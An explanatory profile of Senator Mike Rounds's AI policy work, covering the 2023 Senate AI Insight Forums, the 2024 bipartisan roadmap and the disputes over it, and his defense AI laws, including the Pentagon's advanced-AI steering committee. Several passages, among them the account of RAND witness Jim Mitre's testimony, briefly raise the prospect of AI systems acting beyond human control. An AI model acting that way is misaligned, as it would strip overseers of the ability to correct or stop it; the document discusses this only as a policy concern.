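# Senator Mike Rounds on Artificial Intelligence, National Security and the Senate's AI Roadmap

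## Mike Rounds and the Senate's AI forums, to the end of 2023

Mike Rounds, a Republican, has represented South Dakota in the United States Senate since January 2015. In 2023 he was one of four senators who ran the AI Insight Forums, nine private meetings at which senators heard from more than 150 invited experts on artificial intelligence. The four published policy recommendations, known as the roadmap, in May 2024. Rounds also co-chairs the Senate AI Caucus and has sponsored AI bills on defense and civilian subjects. On 3 November 2026 South Dakotans elected him to a third term with 60.5% of the vote, against 39.5% for the independent Brian Bengs.

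Rounds's early career had little to do with technology. He studied political science at South Dakota State University and became a partner in an insurance and real estate firm. He served in the state senate from 1991 to 2001, the last six years as majority leader, and was governor from 2003 to 2011. In January 2017, the Senate Armed Services Committee set up a cybersecurity subcommittee and made Rounds its first chairman. FedScoop reported that he was taking the post "with limited relevant experience".

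He has been the subcommittee's senior Republican since then. Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025) lists him as chairman from 2017 through 2020, ranking member (the minority party's senior member) from 2021 through 2024, and chairman again from 2025. The subcommittee oversees the military's cyber forces and programs. Rounds was also on the Intelligence Committee by the time of the forums. For 2025 and 2026, he has seats on the Armed Services, Intelligence, Banking, Indian Affairs and Appropriations committees. He joined Appropriations in January 2025.

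### Bills, the defense act and caucuses

A bill becomes law when the House and the Senate pass the same text and the president signs it, or when two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. A bill normally goes to the committee responsible for its subject before the full chamber votes, and most bills get no further. Members introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress, far more than the committees have time to take up, and a chairman who dislikes a bill or has other priorities can leave it off the agenda. In the Senate, a bill that leaves committee usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Any bill that has not passed when the Congress ends expires, and its sponsors must start again.

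The National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, sets policy for the Pentagon, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Members who doubt that their bills would pass on their own therefore try to attach them to the NDAA. Rounds sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version, so he has a way to make AI law that most senators lack.

The Office of Senator Mike Rounds, in *caucus membership*, defines caucuses as informal groups of members with shared interests. They can hold briefings, recruit cosponsors and promote a bill, but they cannot amend one or send it to the floor. Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019. MeriTalk reported at its launch that a main aim was to connect members and their staff with AI experts. Portman retired when the Congress ended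 in January 2023, and Rounds replaced him as co-chair. By that September, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, the caucus had 14 senators and had promoted 15 bipartisan bills that became law. That figure does not show how many of the bills would have failed without the caucus.

### Schumer's working group

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By April 2023 Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat then serving as majority leader, had promised bipartisan AI legislation. On 17 May, the day after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked a Senate panel to regulate the technology, Schumer brought Rounds, Heinrich and the Indiana Republican Todd Young to his office for their first meeting as an AI working group.

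The group was split evenly between the parties because Democrats could not pass a bill alone. They and their allies held 51 Senate seats, nine short of the number needed to end debate, and Republicans controlled the House. Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023) noted that bipartisan groups had recently produced laws on infrastructure, COVID aid and elections. According to NHPR's *Schumer meets with bipartisan group of senators to build a coalition* (2023), Schumer told the Senate he hoped to repeat the success of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law subsidizing American chipmaking, on which he and Young had worked together.

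Young brought that experience, Heinrich his training as an engineer, and Rounds his years on the cyber subcommittee. Rounds also had a personal reason for his interest in AI. His wife Jean died of cancer in November 2021 after treatment that drew on AI. He told Bloomberg Government that some of the treatment was "very, very successful" and extended her life by about five months. He spoke about medicine repeatedly in 2023, and in October the working group held a separate panel on AI in cancer research. DRG News (2023) reported that he predicted incredible advances within five years at the panel.

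Rounds at first told Axios that the group was "not taking ownership of the concept" but giving many ideas somewhere to come together. He also suggested a single wide-ranging AI bill modeled on the NDAA. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat with his own AI bill, doubted that would work and expected separate bills on bias, privacy and other subjects, because comprehensive bills are "really hard to pass".

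Over the summer the four held three closed briefings to teach senators the basics, the first on 13 June. Rounds (2023), in *Weekly Round[s] Up*, had already let ChatGPT write the opening paragraph of his newsletter and said so in the next paragraph. He told Bloomberg Government that the briefings were meant to show that AI is "not a boogeyman" but a machine "that is programmed" and nothing to fear. That was reassuring but somewhat misleading. A system like ChatGPT learns its behavior from data rather than following instructions that developers write line by line, and much of the worry about losing control of AI starts from this fact.

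Rounds was more concerned about China than about AI escaping human control. SDPB (2023) reported that at an August event in Sioux Falls, he and South Dakota's two other members of Congress called China the largest threat to the United States and said it had already passed the country in AI development. Rounds called AI development imperative for national defense. He told Bloomberg Government that his goal was to keep AI development in the United States and make it harder for "near-peer adversaries" to develop their own AI.

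### Nine meetings behind closed doors

Schumer had announced the forums in June, arguing that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for the subject. MeriTalk reported that the forums would run alongside hearings so that Congress could make policy in months instead of years. The dates, subjects and guest lists below come from *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which followed the series for the website Tech Policy Press.

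| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session on AI and the role of government | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
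| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

The first forum lasted all day and drew most of the attention. Its guests included Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, along with union presidents, civil rights leaders and a few researchers. All 100 senators were invited, but the forum was closed to the press and public. Each guest spoke for three minutes, and then Schumer and Rounds moderated the discussion, with Rounds taking the afternoon. The other senators could listen but not ask questions.

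Rounds used his opening remarks to argue for American leadership in AI. According to the prepared text obtained by Elkind (2023), in *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*, he said that rapid progress in AI had prompted calls for "a new Manhattan-like project", and asked whether the original would have happened if the country had not let in Albert Einstein and other foreign scientists. He said America had to lead in AI because it would be "one of the main tools of the modern warfighter". He committed to very little on regulation, saying that how, when and in what role Congress should act was "a matter of debate" and warning against "simple solutions to complex problems".

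Accounts of the discussion come mostly from people who were in the room. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cites one attendee who said that Musk and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt raised existential risks, that Zuckerberg discussed open-source models, and that IBM's Arvind Krishna opposed requiring companies to obtain a license for AI systems. There seemed to be broad support for some kind of independent assessment. Schumer said afterwards that every guest had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. The guests still disagreed, however, about whether Congress should create a new agency or rely on existing ones.

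At a news conference the next day, Schumer conceded that a single policy for all of AI was probably impractical and that election rules might have to come first, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI's wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. Rounds agreed that elections were a priority but warned that free-speech rights would make a deal between the parties "a real challenge". He did not endorse the new regulatory agency that some senators wanted, but relayed a more limited suggestion from the forum for a pool of experts from national laboratories and universities who could advise agencies and Senate committees.

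The forums were meant to educate the whole Senate, but attendance was highest at the first, and the later meetings were shorter. About 20 senators came to at least part of the second forum, VentureBeat reported, compared with 65 to 70 at the first. By 6 December, Miller's lists show only two senators besides the hosts at any part of the forum on long-term risk, and five at any part of the one on national security.

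Schumer opened the forum on long-term risk by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)". These were their rough probabilities that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental tasks) would turn out disastrously or well. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, put his p(doom) in double digits and told Miller that any such figure was unacceptably high. The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejected the question, saying the danger was not something to forecast like the weather because the outcome depends on what people decide to do. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the risk in the same range as other hypothetical and unproven dangers, such as a particle accelerator creating a black hole.

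Several guests answered zero. Russell told Miller that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, and that nobody in the room claimed to know how to keep such systems under control. Russell was a party to the argument, and outsiders cannot check his account because there is no public record of the discussion. Guests also disagreed about which danger should come first. Okezue Bell, president of the youth group Fidutam, described a view shared by several guests that dealing with present harms such as discrimination and disinformation would also help prevent larger ones later.

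The national security forum that followed was closest to Rounds's own work, and it had the least varied guest list. Most guests were from technology and defense companies or were former officials and security analysts, while two civil liberties groups and one union also took part. Schumer referred to China eight times in roughly 450 words of opening remarks and put his first questions to Schmidt, who, like most of the industry guests, called for more government money. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, said participants started from the premise that AI should be used responsibly and discussed how the military could adopt it quickly within that limit. Matthew Biggs, president of a union of engineers and technical workers, objected to companies' talk of "big bets" with billions of public dollars. He asked for strict oversight and for people to be involved in every national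 security decision. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that agencies had raced to deploy AI while enforceable protections for civil rights had "barely taken shape".

### The complaint about access

Critics from both parties had attacked the format before the forums began. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the Washington Examiner (*Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate*, 2023) that technology billionaires who wanted to lobby Congress should do it in public. She argued that hearings were a better tool because senators question witnesses openly and sometimes under oath. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Senator Marco Rubio told Communications Daily (2023) that large companies favor regulation because only they can afford to deal with regulators.

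Rounds responded to the critics by telling the Washington Examiner that the more than 20 guests "compete with one another, they have differing points of view". Young challenged the critics to name people who were missing. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer defended the closed doors by saying that the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished". Bernie Sanders, a critic of large corporations, saw nothing wrong with the arrangement, and Ted Cruz thought senators should hear from everyone and then make up their own minds.

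The guest lists support part of each side's case. Around 60% of the people at the first forum were public figures from prominent technology companies. But of the 108 guests Miller counted over the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society, including unions, and 14 from universities. Industry dominated the first forum, which most senators attended, and the one on national security, but not the series as a whole. Schmidt, Alex Karp of the defense software company Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association were guests at both of those forums.

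The organizers' defense of the secrecy is weaker. Competing executives may well disagree in private, as Rounds said, but voters still could not hear what the executives asked for. Schumer's office published written statements from guests, which give their positions but not the exchanges that followed. Schumer and Rounds said in September that at least some later forums would probably be open to the press, but Miller was still describing the series as private when it ended in December.

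By then members of the group had begun to introduce bills. Rounds, Heinrich and Young had joined Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, on a bill to give researchers shared computing power, and all four members of the working group had sponsored another with AI provisions for defense and finance. Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported that after the last forum Rounds told reporters the group was looking at "five or six" more, but would not name them. The single large AI bill he had floated in May was no longer under discussion. Rounds wanted to hand the subject to the committees, where most bills die. "Now it's time for the committees to actually step in", he said.

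## The May 2024 Senate roadmap and the dispute over it

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group took another five months to write the roadmap, which they published on 15 May 2024 as *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. It has 31 pages, the last ten of which list the guests at the forums. The senators attached no bill. They addressed most of their recommendations to existing committees, and often asked them only to "consider", "explore" or "review" something. Young explained to reporters that "where vagueness was required to come to an agreement, we embrace vagueness", according to Digital Arizona News' *Senators unveil plan for AI regulation, as companies race ahead*, a copy of a Washington Post report.

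### The $32 billion target

In the first of eight policy chapters, on innovation, the senators called for federal spending on non-defense AI to reach at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". Some news reports wrongly spread the sum over three years. The senators took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel that Congress created in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. In March 2021 the commission proposed doubling civilian AI research spending every year for five years, from about $1 billion to $32 billion in 2026, according to Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*. The American Institute of Physics reported that the commission set a separate target of $8 billion a year by 2025 for the Pentagon's AI research.

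By 2024 spending was well behind that schedule. To catch up, the senators proposed that the Appropriations Committee raise AI spending through the ordinary yearly budget and draft an emergency spending bill to fill the gap in the meantime. Emergency money does not count against the legal limits on ordinary spending, so appropriators would not have had to cut other programs. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* that the senators had no plan to pay for any of this, though he expected economic growth from AI to cover the cost.

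Most of the emergency money would have gone to federal agencies and the researchers they support. It would have funded the Energy Department's laboratories, prize competitions for hard scientific problems, and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. Some would also have paid for broader programs authorized in the CHIPS and Science Act, according to Ambrose's *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (2024). The senators also wanted money for the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That January, they had asked appropriators for $10 million to set it up, according to Akin Gump's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024). They gave no figure for defense, but Roll Call's *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour,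 critics say* (2024) reported that Schumer said defense could get an amount similar to the nondefense total.

### Jobs, civil rights, elections, privacy and copyright

The next five chapters are shorter and make mostly softer requests. On the workforce, the senators asked for legislation on retraining and for immigration changes that would help skilled scientists and engineers come to the United States. They also praised a bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics track the jobs that automation destroys and creates.

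The third chapter covers "high impact" uses of AI such as lending, housing and health care. The working group held that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws already apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps. The senators wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where a law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. They also asked committees to consider banning social scoring, in which a government rates citizens on their behavior, and to make sure that laws against child sexual abuse material cover images made with AI.

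They encouraged developers to label AI-generated content and to have protections against false material in place before the November election. They supported a "strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" but asked committees only to consider whether liability for harm from AI needed new standards. The chapter on transparency and copyright raises similar questions about whether developers should have to disclose their training data and whether people need new protection against unauthorized copies of their voice or likeness.

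### When to test a model or hold it back

In the roadmap's chapter on safeguarding against AI risks, the senators favored a "capabilities-based" approach, in which the rules depend on what a system can do. Some experts at the forums had wanted to use technical measures, such as the amount of computation used in training, to decide which systems need watching, while others preferred to classify systems by use. A capabilities-based rule could cover a small model that helps someone make a pathogen and exempt a much larger one that does not. But regulators would need a way to measure the capability. The senators recognized that tests might fall short and suggested that committees look for stand-in measures until better tests existed.

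The roadmap asked committees to work out which circumstances "would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", but it did not call for mandatory testing or suggest a threshold. It left the decision to hold a model back to the companies, which it encouraged to test in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". It also asked committees to support developing and standardizing risk tests, so the standards that models were supposed to meet were still largely undeveloped.

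In the same chapter, the senators also asked committees to explore creating a center where AI companies and the government could share warnings about risks, and to study how the dangers differ between closed models and open-source ones, which anyone can download and modify. The roadmap mentions open source only in the second request, though the Post's reporters wrote that it never did.

### National security and AGI

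In the innovation chapter, the senators listed defense projects for any emergency bill, including military supercomputers, AI that predicts when weapons need maintenance, and software to connect sensors and commanders across the services. In the last chapter, on national security, they asked for legislation to expand the use of AI in American cyber operations, which Rounds's subcommittee oversees. They also asked committees to assess whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy on fully autonomous lethal weapons into law.

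Much of the chapter deals with personnel. The senators wanted better career paths for digital engineers in the military and intelligence agencies, faster security clearances for AI specialists, and more ways for experienced specialists to join the armed forces at a senior level.

On exports, they asked whether the Commerce Department, which controls sales of advanced chips abroad, needed new powers, and whether it was feasible to build security features into the chips. They also asked committees to develop a framework for "when, or if," to restrict exports of powerful AI systems. In the document's most drastic request, they asked committees to work out when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, using approaches like the Energy Department's treatment of nuclear secrets. The law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret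 from the moment anyone produces it, even outside the government. A similar rule for AI could make a company's model a state secret as soon as it was trained.

This chapter, rather than the one on risk, also covers artificial general intelligence (AGI). The working group acknowledged a "significant level of uncertainty" about whether general-purpose systems would achieve AGI, and noted that people disagree about what the term means. It asked committees to define AGI with the help of experts, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and then base a policy on that analysis. This approach is cautious and could be slow. At the December forum, Stuart Russell had objected to treating the outcome as something to forecast at all. Without waiting for a definition, the senators also asked for legislation to ensure that intelligence agencies keep monitoring adversaries' progress toward AGI.

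### How the four presented it

Rounds talked mostly about investment and China. He said that China "now spends probably about 10 times more than we do" on AI development, according to Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024). That could only be true of government money, because private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In an Associated Press story that DRG News carried, Rounds said the proposed spending could help cure some cancers and that better weapons could help the country avoid a war.

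In his newsletter that week, Rounds (2024), in *Weekly Round[s] Up*, described the document as a guide for policy that would "incentivize development in the United States", and said he looked forward to committees taking up the issues "through regular order", meaning the usual hearings and votes. In an August handout for South Dakota legislators, Rounds (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the roadmap supported a "light touch" regulatory approach, a term the group had not used. He listed national security, cancer treatment, the national debt and energy production as areas where AI would matter. He kept only one phrase from the risk chapter, about mitigating "potential long-term risks".

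Schumer put more weight on rules. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he told the Senate that the purpose was to "enhance but also regulate" AI, and he named election bills as among the most urgent. Young called the document the most comprehensive set of bipartisan AI recommendations that Congress had ever issued. Heinrich emphasized guardrails, including for workers, and said the roadmap would prevent the automation of tasks that only humans should do. That was a generous reading, because the senators had only asked committees to evaluate whether there was "a need for best practices" on how much automation suits a given task. The wording was loose enough to allow both Heinrich's reading and Rounds's view that the roadmap took a light touch.

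Rounds's office also published reactions from his state in *South Dakota Stakeholders Respond to Rounds' AI Roadmap*. All were favorable, as one would expect from a senator's press release. José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University and a guest at the workforce forum, praised Rounds's "pivotal role". Dave Bordewyk of the South Dakota NewsMedia Association was glad that the senators had included local journalism. Steve Kolbeck and Mike Weisgram, who were leading the state legislature's summer study of AI, were the most guarded. They supported Rounds's work but added that "human control and oversight must be assured".

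### Spending without rules

Reactions in Washington were much less friendly. Civil rights groups and many academics thought the senators had been specific about the wrong thing. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected their responses. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed to tenant-screening software that attaches one person's criminal or eviction record to another with a similar name. Venzke said the senators had merely acknowledged that "some have concerns" about such harms. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in the roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, called the forums a "stalling tactic" and wanted companies to be required to show that their products are safe before releasing them.

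On 20 May, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) and 52 other organizations and advocates responded with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024). They called for enforceable laws in eleven areas, including discrimination, surveillance of immigrants, workers' control over AI, and competition. They were right that the senators had committed to no binding rules. Their complaint that the roadmap left out the environment was only partly fair. The senators had asked for data on data centers' energy use and for ways to limit it, but their stated concern was competition with China and the cost of energy, not the climate.

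Center for AI Policy's *South Dakotans Have a Unique Opportunity to Call for Safe AI Legislation* criticized Rounds by name, telling his constituents that he was proposing "$32 billion in Silicon Valley handouts" while saying little about safety. "Handouts" is a poor description of a list made up largely of public research programs. AI Now argued more convincingly that public research money could still strengthen the companies that own the computing infrastructure.

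Schumer replied that the group had meant from the outset to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. FedScoop's *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap* reported that he said at the press conference that anything Congress accomplished would have to be bipartisan and come from the committees. His spokeswoman said that he agreed with the advocates' goals and would keep working with them as senators wrote bills. This explains why the four did not write a law themselves, but not why they could recommend a dollar figure to the appropriators and not, say, mandatory audits to the Commerce Committee. Young's remark about vagueness explains that more convincingly, since the two parties agreed about money but not about rules. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had been a guest at the forums, thought that embracing vagueness at that point amounted to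 accepting the status quo. The Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, worried that leaving policy to committees would delay legislation until it was too late, and asked for licensing of the most advanced systems.

Several policy institutes liked the roadmap for the same restraint. The conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024) approved of the absence of research pauses and "complex licensing systems", and of sending decisions to committees that know their sectors. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate* praised the support for NIST and for government data that AI can use, but advised Congress to keep AI funding separate from the general technology budget so that cybersecurity upgrades would not suffer. Hodan Omaar, now speaking for the Center for Data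 Innovation, thought the approach would spare the United States the mistakes of European regulation. Schumer had defended leaving the work to committees on similar grounds, though he had also promised regulation.

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, welcomed much of the roadmap but thought its ideas on export controls and secrecy went too far. He attributed them to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

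### What Congress did with the recommendations

CSIS put federal spending on non-defense AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, about a tenth of what the senators had asked Congress to spend.

The senators had also endorsed six pending bills by number, in whole or in part, and none of the six became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. According to AIP's *Mike Rounds*, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the CREATE AI Act in July 2024. The bill, which would have made NAIRR permanent, went no further. The committee also approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Its sponsors hoped to attach it to that year's NDAA but failed because several Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, objected, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The sponsors tried again in February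 2026.

Election rules stalled over the disagreement Rounds had predicted in 2023. On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three election bills, but the two that would have restricted deceptive content and required labels on political ads got no Republican votes. Republicans argued that the bills would override state laws and could violate candidates' right to free speech. None of the three became law. The comprehensive privacy law the senators wanted did not pass in that Congress either.

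Congress did more about sexual deepfakes, where the parties found it easier to agree. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. On 13 January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In May 2026 Steptoe still listed that bill as having passed only the Senate, and a broader bill to protect people's voices and likenesses had only been introduced.

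When Republicans took the Senate majority in January 2025, John Thune, South Dakota's other senator, replaced Schumer as majority leader. The working group no longer had a member who could decide which bills reached the floor. Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee, which had handled both the CREATE AI Act and the bill he had helped to block. That summer senators fought over whether to suspend state AI laws, a question the working group had not raised in the roadmap.

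Rounds was in a stronger position than before because he was again a subcommittee chairman. The roadmap's defense recommendations could also become law through the NDAA, a route that did not depend on Schumer. The fiscal 2026 NDAA required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. This is the closest Congress has come to the study of AGI that the four senators requested.

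## Rounds's defense AI laws and his views on China and military AI, 2023 to 2026

Rounds had been attaching AI measures to the NDAA since 2023. That summer the four members of the working group added several to the Senate's version of the fiscal 2024 act, and two became law in December. One required the Pentagon to develop a "bug bounty" program to pay outside researchers for finding flaws in the large AI models it was starting to use. The other required a study of weaknesses in military AI applications. Congress left out a proposed report on how regulators oversee AI in finance.

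The next year Rounds sponsored a pilot program to test whether AI software could make the Pentagon's depots, shipyards and other manufacturing facilities run more efficiently. The military overhauls ships, aircraft and vehicles at these sites, and delays there keep weapons out of service. According to his office's *Rounds Introduces Artificial Intelligence Policy Package*, the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2025 NDAA contained the measure from the start. The final law, signed in December 2024, included a pilot of this kind.

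When Congress finished the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Rounds's office highlighted a new task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computer systems where military staff can try AI tools without affecting real operations. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an assessment for the Institute for Law and AI, praised Congress for including beginners as well as experts. They also thought the task force would need a plan for moving successful experiments into regular use, which the law does not spell out.

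These measures help the Pentagon find flaws, try software and train people, but none of them restricts what the military may do with AI. That is consistent with Rounds's views, since he worries more about slow adoption than about misuse. The committee on AGI was more ambitious.

### The AGI committee

On 25 March 2025 Rounds chaired a hearing of his cybersecurity subcommittee on AI. Only he and the senior Democrat, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, attended the open session. The first witness, Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plausible enough, and its consequences serious enough, for the government to plan for it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), records Mitre asking what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million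 programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of people.

Mitre described five problems. AGI might produce a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back. It might shift power more gradually toward the countries that adopt it best. It might teach people without expertise to build dangerous weapons. It might act on its own, beyond human control. The race to build it might also start a war. Mitre said later in the hearing that the Pentagon was not doing enough to anticipate what AI would be able to do in two to five years.

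Four months later, on 31 July, Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have assigned that work to senior Pentagon officials on an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. President Trump signed a revised version into law on 18 December 2025 as Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text.

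Much of Rounds's bill survived. Under both texts, the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the military services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the chief digital and AI officer. Both texts set deadlines of 1 April 2026 for creating the committee and 31 January 2027 for its report to Congress. The Pentagon must publish the report except for any classified annex. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027.

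The main changes concern what the committee has to study.

| Subject | Rounds's bill, S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Scope | AGI | AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
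| Policy for advanced AI | Only a strategy for adopting AGI | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing advanced AI and reducing its risks, as well as a strategy |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy guardrails | Ethical, policy and technical guardrails to prevent misuse and, where practical, preserve human decision-making |
| Human override | No mention | An assessment of effects on commanders, including people's ability to override AI |
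| Resources | Funding needs, including purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Section 1535 gives more attention to risk than Rounds's bill did. His bill called for a strategy for "adoption" of AGI, with guardrails as one part, while the law calls for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight". The law also requires the committee to consider how commanders would keep control of a mission when they rely on AI. The committee must assess whether people could override a system, but Section 1535 does not require the Pentagon to build or buy only systems that people can override.

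Congress also dropped the definition of AGI in Rounds's bill. The roadmap had asked for a definition, but this one was loose. A system needed only the "potential" to match people at most cognitive tasks, and experts could argue about whether the best models of 2026 already qualify. Section 1535 refers to AGI repeatedly without defining it, so the officials on the committee can decide what counts. This matters less than it would have under Rounds's bill because the law covers all AI more advanced than existing systems, whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

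The other significant loss is Rounds's list of funding methods, which the law leaves out. He wanted the committee to consider loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments, in which the government promises to buy a product before a company has built it. These methods could have given the Pentagon some influence over what private companies develop. The law calls only for an estimate of the resources the military would need.

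Both texts devote more space to foreign AI than to some of the dangers Mitre raised. The committee must study how adversaries might develop and use AGI, and prepare ways to counter it. Neither text directs the committee to examine whether an arms race would make war more likely, or mentions an AI system escaping human control, although the committee could consider loss of control under its broader duty to reduce risks.

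It is hard to tell how much of the final text was Rounds's work. AIP's *A bill to require the Secretary of Defense to establish the Artificial* (2025) lists one cosponsor, a Democrat, and no action on the bill after its introduction. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reported in December that the provision was in the House-Senate compromise NDAA, but did not identify who wrote the changes. The membership list, deadlines and many of the duties in the law match those in Rounds's bill so closely that the law must derive from that bill or an earlier draft. He also sat on the committee that handled the Senate's NDAA.

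The usual count of a senator's bills that became law would not include this. Votewiser's *Mike Rounds SD Republican Senator* counts 65 bills and resolutions he had introduced in the current Congress by 29 November 2026, and none had become law under its own number.

### What has become of it

The committee may have less power than its membership suggests. In July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues pointed out that Congress had given it no dedicated staff or budget. Its senior members have little spare time and could easily delegate the work to subordinates with less power to settle disagreements. The committee is required to meet only once every three months, so its full membership might meet just three or four times before its report is due. But they also noted that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, and that a deadline from Congress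 can force officials to deal with a subject they would otherwise put off.

As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the Pentagon had set up the committee by the April deadline or held a meeting. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, since the law does not require it to announce either step. Outsiders may therefore learn little about the committee's work until the report comes out.

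Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who also sits on the Armed Services Committee, had asked about it in March. In a letter published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he requested a staff briefing within 60 days. Banks wanted the committee to study whether AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and whether that could give one country a lasting lead. He also asked how well the United States could detect secret Chinese AI projects and how China might sabotage American ones. His questions are more specific than those Congress wrote into Section 1535, but nearly all concern China and hardly any concern the Pentagon's own use of AI.

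Basumallik and colleagues found the letter encouraging because steady interest from even one or two members could keep the committee from becoming a formality. They also worried that the committee will have no further deadlines in the 11 months between the report and its expiry. As a subcommittee chairman, Rounds could use hearings to press the Pentagon during that period.

### The case for speed

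Rounds bases his argument for military AI on the belief that China will not wait. He opened the March 2025 hearing by referring to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had surprised many American officials that January. He warned that unless the United States acted soon, "China will not be playing catch up. We will." He later told Mitre that the United States "can't slow down" because its competitors would pull ahead, and asked how it could keep going without losing sight of the dangers.

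Mitre agreed that America should stay ahead. He advised the government to learn what the latest systems can do, experiment with military uses, and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control or a sudden Chinese lead. He had also told the senators that adopting a technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. That supports Rounds's wish to get AI into the armed forces quickly. Mitre's warning about arms races is harder to reconcile with that wish, and Rounds did not ask him about the warning.

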